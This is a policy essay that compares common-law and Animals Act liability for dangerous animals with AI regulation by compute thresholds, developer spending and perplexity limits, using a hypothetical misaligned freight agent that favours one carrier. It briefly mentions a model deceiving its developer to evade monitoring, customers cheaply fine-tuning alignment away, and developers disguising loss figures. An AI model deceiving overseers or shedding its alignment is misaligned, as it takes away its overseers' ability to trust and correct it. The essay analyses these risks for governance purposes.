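The common law divided animals into wild and domestic kinds, a distinction that Ireland's Law Reform Commission explained in a 1977 working paper. Someone injured by a domestic animal had to prove that this particular animal had a vicious tendency and that its keeper knew about it. With a wild animal, the law presumed that the keeper knew, and no evidence could overturn the presumption. *Section 42 Injuries By Wild Animals* describes an 1890 case in which the exhibitors of an elephant had to pay even though the jury found that they had not known it was dangerous.

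That decision bound Devlin, but he also gave reasons for not treating Burmese elephants as a separate, tamer kind. Judges can be expected to know roughly how elephants behave, but not how this varies from country to country. If he made an exception for Burmese elephants, someone would ask for another for females, which were said to be more docile, and the rule would split into tiny categories. A developer that wanted its line of aligned agents classed separately would face the same objection.

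The circus also argued that the harm hadn't come from any savagery. Devlin answered with the example of a person who wakes to find an escaped tiger on the bed and has a heart attack. The tiger's owner is liable even if the tiger was friendly. The circus also couldn't escape liability on the ground that somebody else had brought the dog.

A rule that classifies animals by species can also favour a keeper whose animal isn't gentle. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), a camel crushed the hand of a zoo visitor who was feeding it apples. The Court of Appeal classed camels as domestic because people all over the world use them for work. The zoo didn't know that this camel was dangerous, so the visitor lost.

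Which species the law treats as dangerous depends partly on local custom. A court in British-ruled Burma refused to follow the 1890 decision because so many people there worked with elephants. It instead required proof of negligence or of a known vicious temper.

### The two rules of the Animals Act 1971

Parliament replaced the common law rules with the Animals Act 1971, which still applies in England. A species is dangerous under the Act if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults normally have characteristics that make them likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or that make any damage they do cause likely to be severe.

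The keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is strictly liable for any damage it causes, so the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Neither taking every precaution nor believing the animal harmless is a defence. The keeper can escape liability only in a few situations, such as when the injured person was entirely to blame or had accepted the risk. Burmese elephants would still count as dangerous, because the test is whether people domesticate the species in Britain. Camels would probably now count as dangerous too.

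For all other animals, the keeper is strictly liable only if the claimant proves three things:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- That likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species don't normally have, or normally have only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".
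- The keeper knew of those characteristics.

### A frightened horse

The second of these requirements has caused most of the difficulty, as the House of Lords' decision in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) shows. One night in 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through an electric fence and a wooden one and fled about a mile to a main road, where one of them hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car, injuring him badly. The trial judge found nothing wrong with the owners' fencing, so the claim depended on strict liability.

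Any horse might bolt if frightened enough. The owners could therefore argue that theirs had done nothing abnormal and that the Act covers only animals that differ from the rest of their kind. But horses don't bolt in ordinary conditions, so Mr Mirvahedy could argue that bolting is a characteristic they have only "in particular circumstances". The court accepted his reading by three votes to two.

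Under this reading, the requirement rules out very little, because almost anything an animal does is normal for its species in some circumstances. The textbook chapter *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) quotes a later judge who said the decision had led to the "virtual emasculation" of this part of the Act. The requirement still excludes a few accidents. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the keeper isn't liable under the Act, because cows are heavy at all times and the stumble was a mere accident. If an elephant did the same, its keeper would be liable, because the first rule covers any damage.

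Judges also disagree about how common a reaction must be to count as a characteristic. In 2012 the Court of Appeal considered a horse that galloped off while wearing an unfamiliar bridle without a bit. Fewer than 1% of horses react that way. Two of the three judges doubted that anything so rare could be a characteristic, and the third thought it was normal behaviour for a horse with new equipment.

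Some of this confusion comes from Parliament's changes to the bill. The test in the Law Commission's original draft, reprinted in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), was only whether the animal itself had dangerous characteristics that its keeper knew about, with no comparison to the rest of its species. The judge in a case about a fall from a horse, reported in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025), noted that the section had been criticized repeatedly for fifty years.

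### The advantage of not knowing

The knowledge requirement can reward a keeper who doesn't check whether an animal is dangerous. Suppose two families buy dogs from the same litter, and both dogs tend to attack people carrying handbags, as a dog in a 1982 case did. One family pays a trainer to assess its dog and learns about the tendency. The other never checks. If each dog bites a visitor, the first family is liable and the second may not be, because the Act requires that the keeper actually knew, not just that the keeper ought to have known.

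According to Mulheron, a cow in a 2008 case had twice been calm when a farmer took a calf away from her. The third time, she climbed a high gate, jumped a 12-foot cattle grid and reached a road, where a car hit her and a passenger died. Litigation Letter's *The cow as a wild animal* reports that the judge rejected strict liability because the farmer had not known of the relevant characteristics.

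Courts have limited this advantage. The keeper of a horse that has never reared can still be liable if he knows that horses in general tend to rear in the circumstances, as Thompsons Solicitors' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* explains. The Act also treats a keeper as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew, so an owner can't rely on ignorance merely because he left the stables to an employee. A careless keeper may also be liable for negligence, although Mulheron finds that such claims usually fail. Ignorance therefore helps a keeper most when the harm comes from a habit peculiar to one animal.

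The misaligned freight agent's tendency to favor one carrier is such a habit. If a similar rule applied to software, a wholesaler who never read the booking log would be in a better legal position than one who read it every morning. A law that depends on what a developer knows about its model's abilities can likewise give the developer a reason not to investigate them.

### Kinds and individuals

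A rule about kinds is easy to apply, because a court that knows the animal was an elephant needs no evidence about her temper. However, it covers gentle elephants as well as savage ones. In Schuett's terms, it is practicable but over-inclusive. A law that covers every model above a certain amount of training compute is also a rule about kinds.

A rule that considers each animal individually gives credit for training, but someone then has to prove what the animal is like, and a clean record is imperfect evidence. A Canadian case document published by Animal Justice (2014) describes a bottle-raised tiger that lived with a Labrador and had never attacked anyone before the incident that led to the lawsuit. Its owner had noticed that Siberian tigers seem calmer in cold weather and can be bad-tempered in summer. Claude's good results on familiar tests were imperfect evidence for the same reason.

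Another reason to cover tame animals, apart from the difficulty of proof, is that training does not reduce the harm they are physically able to do. Training changed the circus elephant's tendencies but not her weight, so a moment of irritation that would have been trivial in a terrier brought down a booth. Similarly, even an aligned agent can cause a large loss through a single misreading if it can move large sums of money.

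*Mirvahedy* shows that a rule about individuals may still rely on kinds. Suppose the rule applied to the aligned agent, and the agent misread a container number and sent the wrong goods. The wholesaler could say that the agent had never done this before. The customer could reply that agents in general misread images in certain conditions, and that the wholesaler knew this.

### Why strict liability leaves a reason to train

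The first rule makes a circus pay for the harm its elephants do, but it doesn't ban keeping them. Suppose an untrained elephant has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing an injury that costs £100,000, and training cuts the chance to 1 in 200. The circus's expected bill falls from £5,000 to £500 a year, so training is worth paying for if it costs less than £4,500 a year. The law creates this incentive without having to measure the elephant's temper, because a calmer elephant causes fewer accidents.

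If the law exempted trained elephants instead, the circus would only need to train its elephants well enough to pass the legal test, and victims would bear the cost of the remaining accidents. A ban on elephants would remove the incentive to train them. The Sanders and Casar bill would likewise remove the incentive to align superintelligence, whereas strict liability for AI would let developers profit from better alignment.

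Liability works less well when the possible harm is greater than the keeper can pay. A circus worth £50,000 can lose no more than £50,000, even if its elephants injure a whole audience. This is one reason to add duties that apply before any accident. A separate British law of 1976 requires keepers of certain dangerous animals, also listed by species, to have a licence and insurance.

### Comparing AI systems with animals

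Several legal writers have proposed borrowing these rules for AI. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggests that courts could treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and systems that seem harmless or have "a proven safety record" like domestic ones. This is hard to reconcile with his own example of a pet wolf, whose owner must pay for the chickens it kills even if it had always been tame. The proposal works better if the safety record is that of a whole type of system rather than one copy, since camels came to be legally classed as domestic through long experience with camels in general.

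*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the Animals Act to treat the user of an AI agent as its keeper. It makes strict liability depend on whether the user knew the agent was dangerous, and it concedes that a user might escape liability if the agent had never misbehaved before. This gap arises because the proposal mixes the Act's two rules. A keeper's knowledge is irrelevant under the Act's rule for dangerous species, so a law that put powerful agents in that class would not have the gap. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that horse accidents are the best comparison for self-driving cars, because a car, like a horse, can act independently of what the person in charge intends. A court that accepted this comparison would have to deal with the considerable confusion in the law after *Mirvahedy*.

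Other writers reject the comparison. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that it misleads people about robots' moral status and about legal liability, although a review of their paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) finds only some of their criticisms valid. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that dogs had traits before people intervened, whereas people engineer a machine's behaviour. This contrast isn't absolute, since breeders have shaped dogs for centuries and developers don't choose every behaviour their models acquire, but it still supports holding the developer liable as well as the user.

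A more practical problem is that AI systems have no natural species. A judge could classify a camel by asking how camels behave around the world, but an AI agent could be grouped with other copies of the same model, with all language models, or with all software that can spend money. Each class would have a different safety record. Lawmakers would have to choose one, and developers would lobby for the class that made their own product look safe.

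One elephant's bad temper reveals little about the next elephant, but if one copy of an AI agent favours a carrier, every identical copy given the same instructions and tools probably will too. A wholesaler may see one odd booking while the developer receives complaints from hundreds of customers. A rule based only on what the user knew would ignore the developer, who has the best evidence. The Animals Act partly addresses this, because an animal can have more than one keeper at once, such as its owner and the person looking after it.

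Software also changes far more abruptly after its sale than an animal does, since a developer can update an agent overnight and a customer can retrain it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) traces strict liability to the idea that someone has created a danger and can control it. On that reasoning, the developer should be mainly responsible for a faulty update, and the customer for careless retraining.

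*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) compares AI systems with employees rather than animals. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they didn't know the employee was unreliable. Under this comparison, a court need not decide what counts as an AI system's species. But it must usually find that the employee did something wrong, which is harder to judge when the worker is a program. Mrs Behrens needed a rule that made the circus pay even though its elephant had done nothing wrong by any ordinary standard.

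## Definitions based on training compute

Some laws cover AI models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Like the English rule that classes all elephants as dangerous, however tame, these laws apply regardless of how an individual model behaves. Alignment can still affect the count, because alignment training also uses computation.

### How developers estimate the number

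A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for many large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in floating-point operations, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter.

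Suppose the model behind the freight agents has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under 10^25, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

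A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips running at half their top speed of 300 trillion operations per second, for a total of about 10^23 operations.

Neither method uses information about the model's behaviour. Suppose the developer makes two copies of the freight model and trains each for another 1.5 × 10^24 operations. The developer rewards one copy for following instructions but, because of a mistake in the data, rewards the other for favouring one carrier. Both copies finish at 1.05 × 10^25 operations, so a law based on compute treats them alike.

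Without the extra training, the model would have stayed below the EU's threshold. Alignment training can therefore bring a model into a law's scope, which is the opposite of the original worry. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, so the extra training would cost only about $1 million.

### Whether alignment training counts

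The developer might argue that alignment training should not count, because Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", whereas alignment mainly changes a model's disposition. This argument would probably fail under the Commission's guidelines, which include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, as alignment training does. California's SB 53 also expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

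| Use of compute | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that update the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training a separate reward model to score the main model's answers | No |
| Safety tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave | No |
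| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a model learns from another's outputs | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

A developer can therefore test its model as much as it likes without raising the count, but alignment training does raise it. *Hyperdimensional's Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. The freight model's developer could stay under 10^25 by cutting the alignment training by just over a third. It could also keep all the alignment training and pretrain on 14 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24. Cutting 7% of the text would probably do less damage than cutting a third of the alignment training, so the rule gives developers only a weak reason to neglect alignment.

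Leaving alignment training out of the count would create a bigger problem, because a developer could describe a whole round of reinforcement learning as alignment even if it rewarded the model for solving math problems as well as for being honest.

The number is also inexact, because providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of their estimate. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for a model that took up to 1.17 × 10^25.

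Who does the extra training also matters. The Commission treats a provider's own later work as part of the same model, even after release. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which for the freight model is 3 × 10^24. If a customer did the alignment training, at 1.5 × 10^24, neither company would exceed a threshold, although the finished model could be identical to one the developer had aligned itself.

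### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

| Rule | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | As a guide, models above 10^23 operations that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| EU, models with systemic risk | General-purpose models presumed to qualify above 10^25 | The duties above, plus testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
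| California, frontier developers | Companies that train a general-purpose model above 10^26 | Transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents |
| California, large frontier developers | The same, with group revenue above $500 million a year | The duties above, plus publishing and following a safety framework |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | Nearly the same two groups as California | Broadly similar duties, with enforcement from January 2027 |

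The EU's 10^23 line is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while an unusually versatile model below the line can be one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines and shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that academics and non-profit groups had trained the smaller models among its examples purely for research. The freight model can write, plan and negotiate, so it is a general-purpose model before and after alignment.

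California's SB 53 combines the compute threshold with an ordinary definition of AI. A model must be a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to produce outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. Both copies meet this definition for the same reasons they meet the one in the EU's AI Act. But SB 53 would not cover them, because neither copy reaches 10^26 operations, the threshold that S. 2938 also uses.

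Once SB 53 applies, a model's behaviour affects what its developer must report. For example, the developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The developer of a misaligned model might have more to report, but alignment would not remove the duty to report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. The New York State Senate's text of the original bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the bill also covered models produced by distillation if the compute cost at least $5 million.

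Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, the new definition of a frontier model has no cost test or separate rule for distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a $500 million revenue threshold now determines which developers count as large. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, so the wholesaler has no duties under this law.

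More changes may follow. The White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions in SB 53. According to its web page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition based on alignment would do badly on all three criteria.

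A fixed number also limits officials' discretion. *ARI's Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an advocacy group, objects that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". With a compute threshold, developers can at least calculate whether they have passed 10^26 operations.

### Article 52 and the aligned model

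The EU's 10^25 threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the provider proves otherwise. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Alignment seems like such a characteristic, and if the Commission accepted that argument, the aligned copy could leave the systemic-risk category while the misaligned copy stayed in it.

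The European Commission rejects this argument in paragraph 40 of its guidelines. Mitigations that a provider has made or plans to make are "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model. The Commission reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider may use its safeguards to meet that duty. If the safeguards also excluded the model, the provider would no longer be required to have them, which is the same circularity that arises with human oversight under Article 14.

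The Commission will consider evidence that a model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and preferably a description of the model's design and data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

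The freight model's provider might succeed on this ground. The model is only 5% above the compute threshold, which the Commission would take into account, and the most advanced models become more capable over time. But the misaligned copy's provider could submit the same evidence of limited ability. The duties for systemic-risk models would still apply in both cases while the Commission considered the arguments. If the Commission accepted them, the provider would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts.

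The developer of the aligned copy can point out that Article 52 allows for a model that has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The Commission concedes that such cases may exist but gives no example. If a provider can't rely on safeguards, it is hard to see what else would make a very capable model safe. The developer could add that alignment, unlike a filter added afterwards, is part of the model itself and is therefore a "specific characteristic" in the plainest sense.

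A court could accept this reply, since the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. The Commission still has the better argument. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and alignment does not remove those capabilities. Alignment can also be easy to undo, and no current test could prove to a court that a model is aligned in general.

### The case for counting compute

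Heim and Koessler's main argument for training compute is that developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can calculate the compute before the model exists. The EU relies on this when it requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even if training isn't finished. A law that depended on alignment could not apply that early, so it could not, for example, require developers to protect the model from theft during training.

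A large training run is also hard to hide. One Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, pretraining the freight model would take 1,000 of these chips about 47 weeks. A company that rents out the chips can see how much they ran without seeing the developer's code or data.

Developers would also find it hard to evade a compute threshold by training with less compute, because a model trained with less compute and the same methods is usually less capable. They could much more easily lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. A high threshold also spares small companies, because reaching it is expensive. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

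They admit that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each link has exceptions. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter. Models above a compute threshold would undergo tests and risk assessments, which would determine most of the safeguards they need. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before ordering a full study.

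### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, describes a case almost identical to that of the two agents. Two models have equal training compute, but only one has had safety alignment. A compute threshold assigns both the same level of risk, although the aligned one is much less dangerous to society.

Hooker is right about the risk, but a law has to cover both models before officials can order tests of them, as they could under S. 2938. Her objection is much stronger against a law that attaches heavy consequences to compute alone, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, whose pause starts at 10^25 operations.

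Hooker also argues that compute is becoming a worse predictor of what a model can do, because better data and training methods let small models beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. This comparison exaggerates the point because it counts parameters, not operations. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but only about five times the compute. The example still supports Hooker's argument, since the model with less compute did better.

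She also notes that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one such model had already used six times that much compute without seeming any riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

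Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would go out of date less quickly. However, a developer could no longer be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors did that year.

### What has changed since 2024

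Both sides wrote before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on extra computation while a model is in use. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put all training after pretraining at 10% to 20% of the total. In the freight example it is 14%, and under Heim and Koessler's advice that alignment training could never have pushed the model over the threshold. The EU and California were right to count all training compute, because a law that counted only pretraining today would ignore a growing source of ability.

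Compute at the time of use is harder to deal with. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on an answer, and none of the three laws counts that work. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra work might make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

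Counting this compute would make a model's legal status depend on how its customers use it. The wholesaler might push its agent over the threshold by letting it think longer about a difficult shipment. Extra thinking also can't make a weak model arbitrarily strong, though it may make a fairly good one much better. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

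Distillation creates a similar gap. Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × 10^24 operations. A student model with 20 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24. Under the EU's guidelines, the student's total is 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the 10^25 threshold, even if training the parent took 10^26.

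*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the compute used to train the parent model, to stop developers from evading the threshold. But every small model with a very large parent would then exceed the threshold, however little it had learned. New York's original rule, which set a separate minimum cost for distilled models, was a sensible compromise, but the amendment removed it.

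Each year, more efficient training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so more capable systems can fall below a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. Caputo (2025) saw another threat in growing evidence that gains from pretraining were ending. That concern now looks premature, because OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

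Developers also keep building larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A threshold can therefore miss a capable small model while covering many large ones that are no longer exceptional. It needs regular updates, but updating it doesn't make alignment part of the test. Aligned and misaligned models benefit equally from better methods, a capable parent model or more computation at inference.

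Compute thresholds can, however, miss small changes made after release. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pretraining compute. For the freight model, that is less than 9 × 10^22 operations, far below the one-third threshold that would make a customer the provider of a new model. A customer could undo the model's alignment with that much training without crossing any compute threshold. If the law covers only the original developer, someone still has to monitor what customers do to their copies.

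### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws on advanced AI should apply to large developers, whatever the properties of any one model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

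They also list questions that anyone setting a compute threshold has to answer, such as whether synthetic data or a failed training run counts. The Commission answered several of these in its guidelines eleven days after the paper appeared, but one of the hardest remains. The guidelines exclude research compute that helps a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exclusion applies if an AI model discovers a more efficient way to train its successor, and developers are trying to automate this kind of research.

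Regulating the company avoids that question and the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. It also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable training method from spies or running many small models together as a powerful system.

Under such a law, the two agents would have the same status if they came from the same company, but their status could differ for reasons unrelated to alignment if they didn't. Spending on alignment could still have a small effect, as it does on a compute count. A company that spent $950 million training its models and $60 million aligning them would pass the $1 billion mark, because the sample wording covers any activity intended to develop or train advanced models.

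A revenue test, like the one in California's SB 53, doesn't have this side effect, but it can miss a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet. SB 53 partly solves this by also testing training compute. A start-up without revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, although it is exempt from the duties of a large developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

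Companies might try to avoid a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. In banking and labour law, courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. Few companies develop the most advanced models, so an attempt by one of them to split itself up would be obvious.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small companies. Five engineers who retrain a published model to help people make biological weapons might spend only a few thousand dollars, far below any spending or compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to risks from models behind the frontier. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

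## Definitions based on measured capability

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The compulsory tests in S. 2938 apply only above that number, so they would not cover these models. A law could cover them by defining models by what they can do, regardless of how much computation their training took.

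The two freight agents have equal abilities, so a law that defines AI by capability would in principle cover both or neither. But alignment can change the result when someone measures those abilities.

### How perplexity works

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it has never seen. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a test sentence ends with three tokens, and the model had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those numbers:

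(0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.84

Perplexity is e^0.84, or about 2.3, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the last token a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the loss would fall to 0.71 and the perplexity to 2.0.

Developers measure perplexity on the base model, which has finished pretraining but has not had any alignment training. The two freight agents started from the same base model, so they have the same perplexity, and a law based on this number could not distinguish them.

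### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

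Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

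The limits would apply to aligned systems too. Altman and Brockman write that even if developers perfectly align an AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would loosen the limits as confidence in alignment methods grows. However, neither their proposal nor Sanders's draft bill on data centres would exempt an individual model because it behaves well.

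OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Between those two losses, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but says he does not know what they will be. A legislator who set a legal threshold at 0.70 would therefore not know which capabilities it would cover.

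In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was partly catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years.

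Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a legal test because it measures a result of training. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with less compute, the model's perplexity doesn't get worse, so the model stays covered. Evidence also links perplexity to ability. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted performance on 12 sets of tasks regardless of model size, and that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

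Ordinary benchmarks go out of date faster. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. A law passed that year to cover every model scoring above 85% would have covered GPT-4 by 2023, and later models scored only slightly above that threshold. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much more than 93%, and the exam can no longer distinguish the strongest models from good ones.

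### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant.

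His best evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index combines many benchmarks and puts models and tests on one scale, so a model can be scored without being run on every test.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
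| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the minimum a model can do, and that later training can add a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

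Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much this matters. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would be exactly the same for them, since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

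Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some of its recent incidents. So a law whose coverage did not depend on alignment could still make models less aligned by changing how companies train them.

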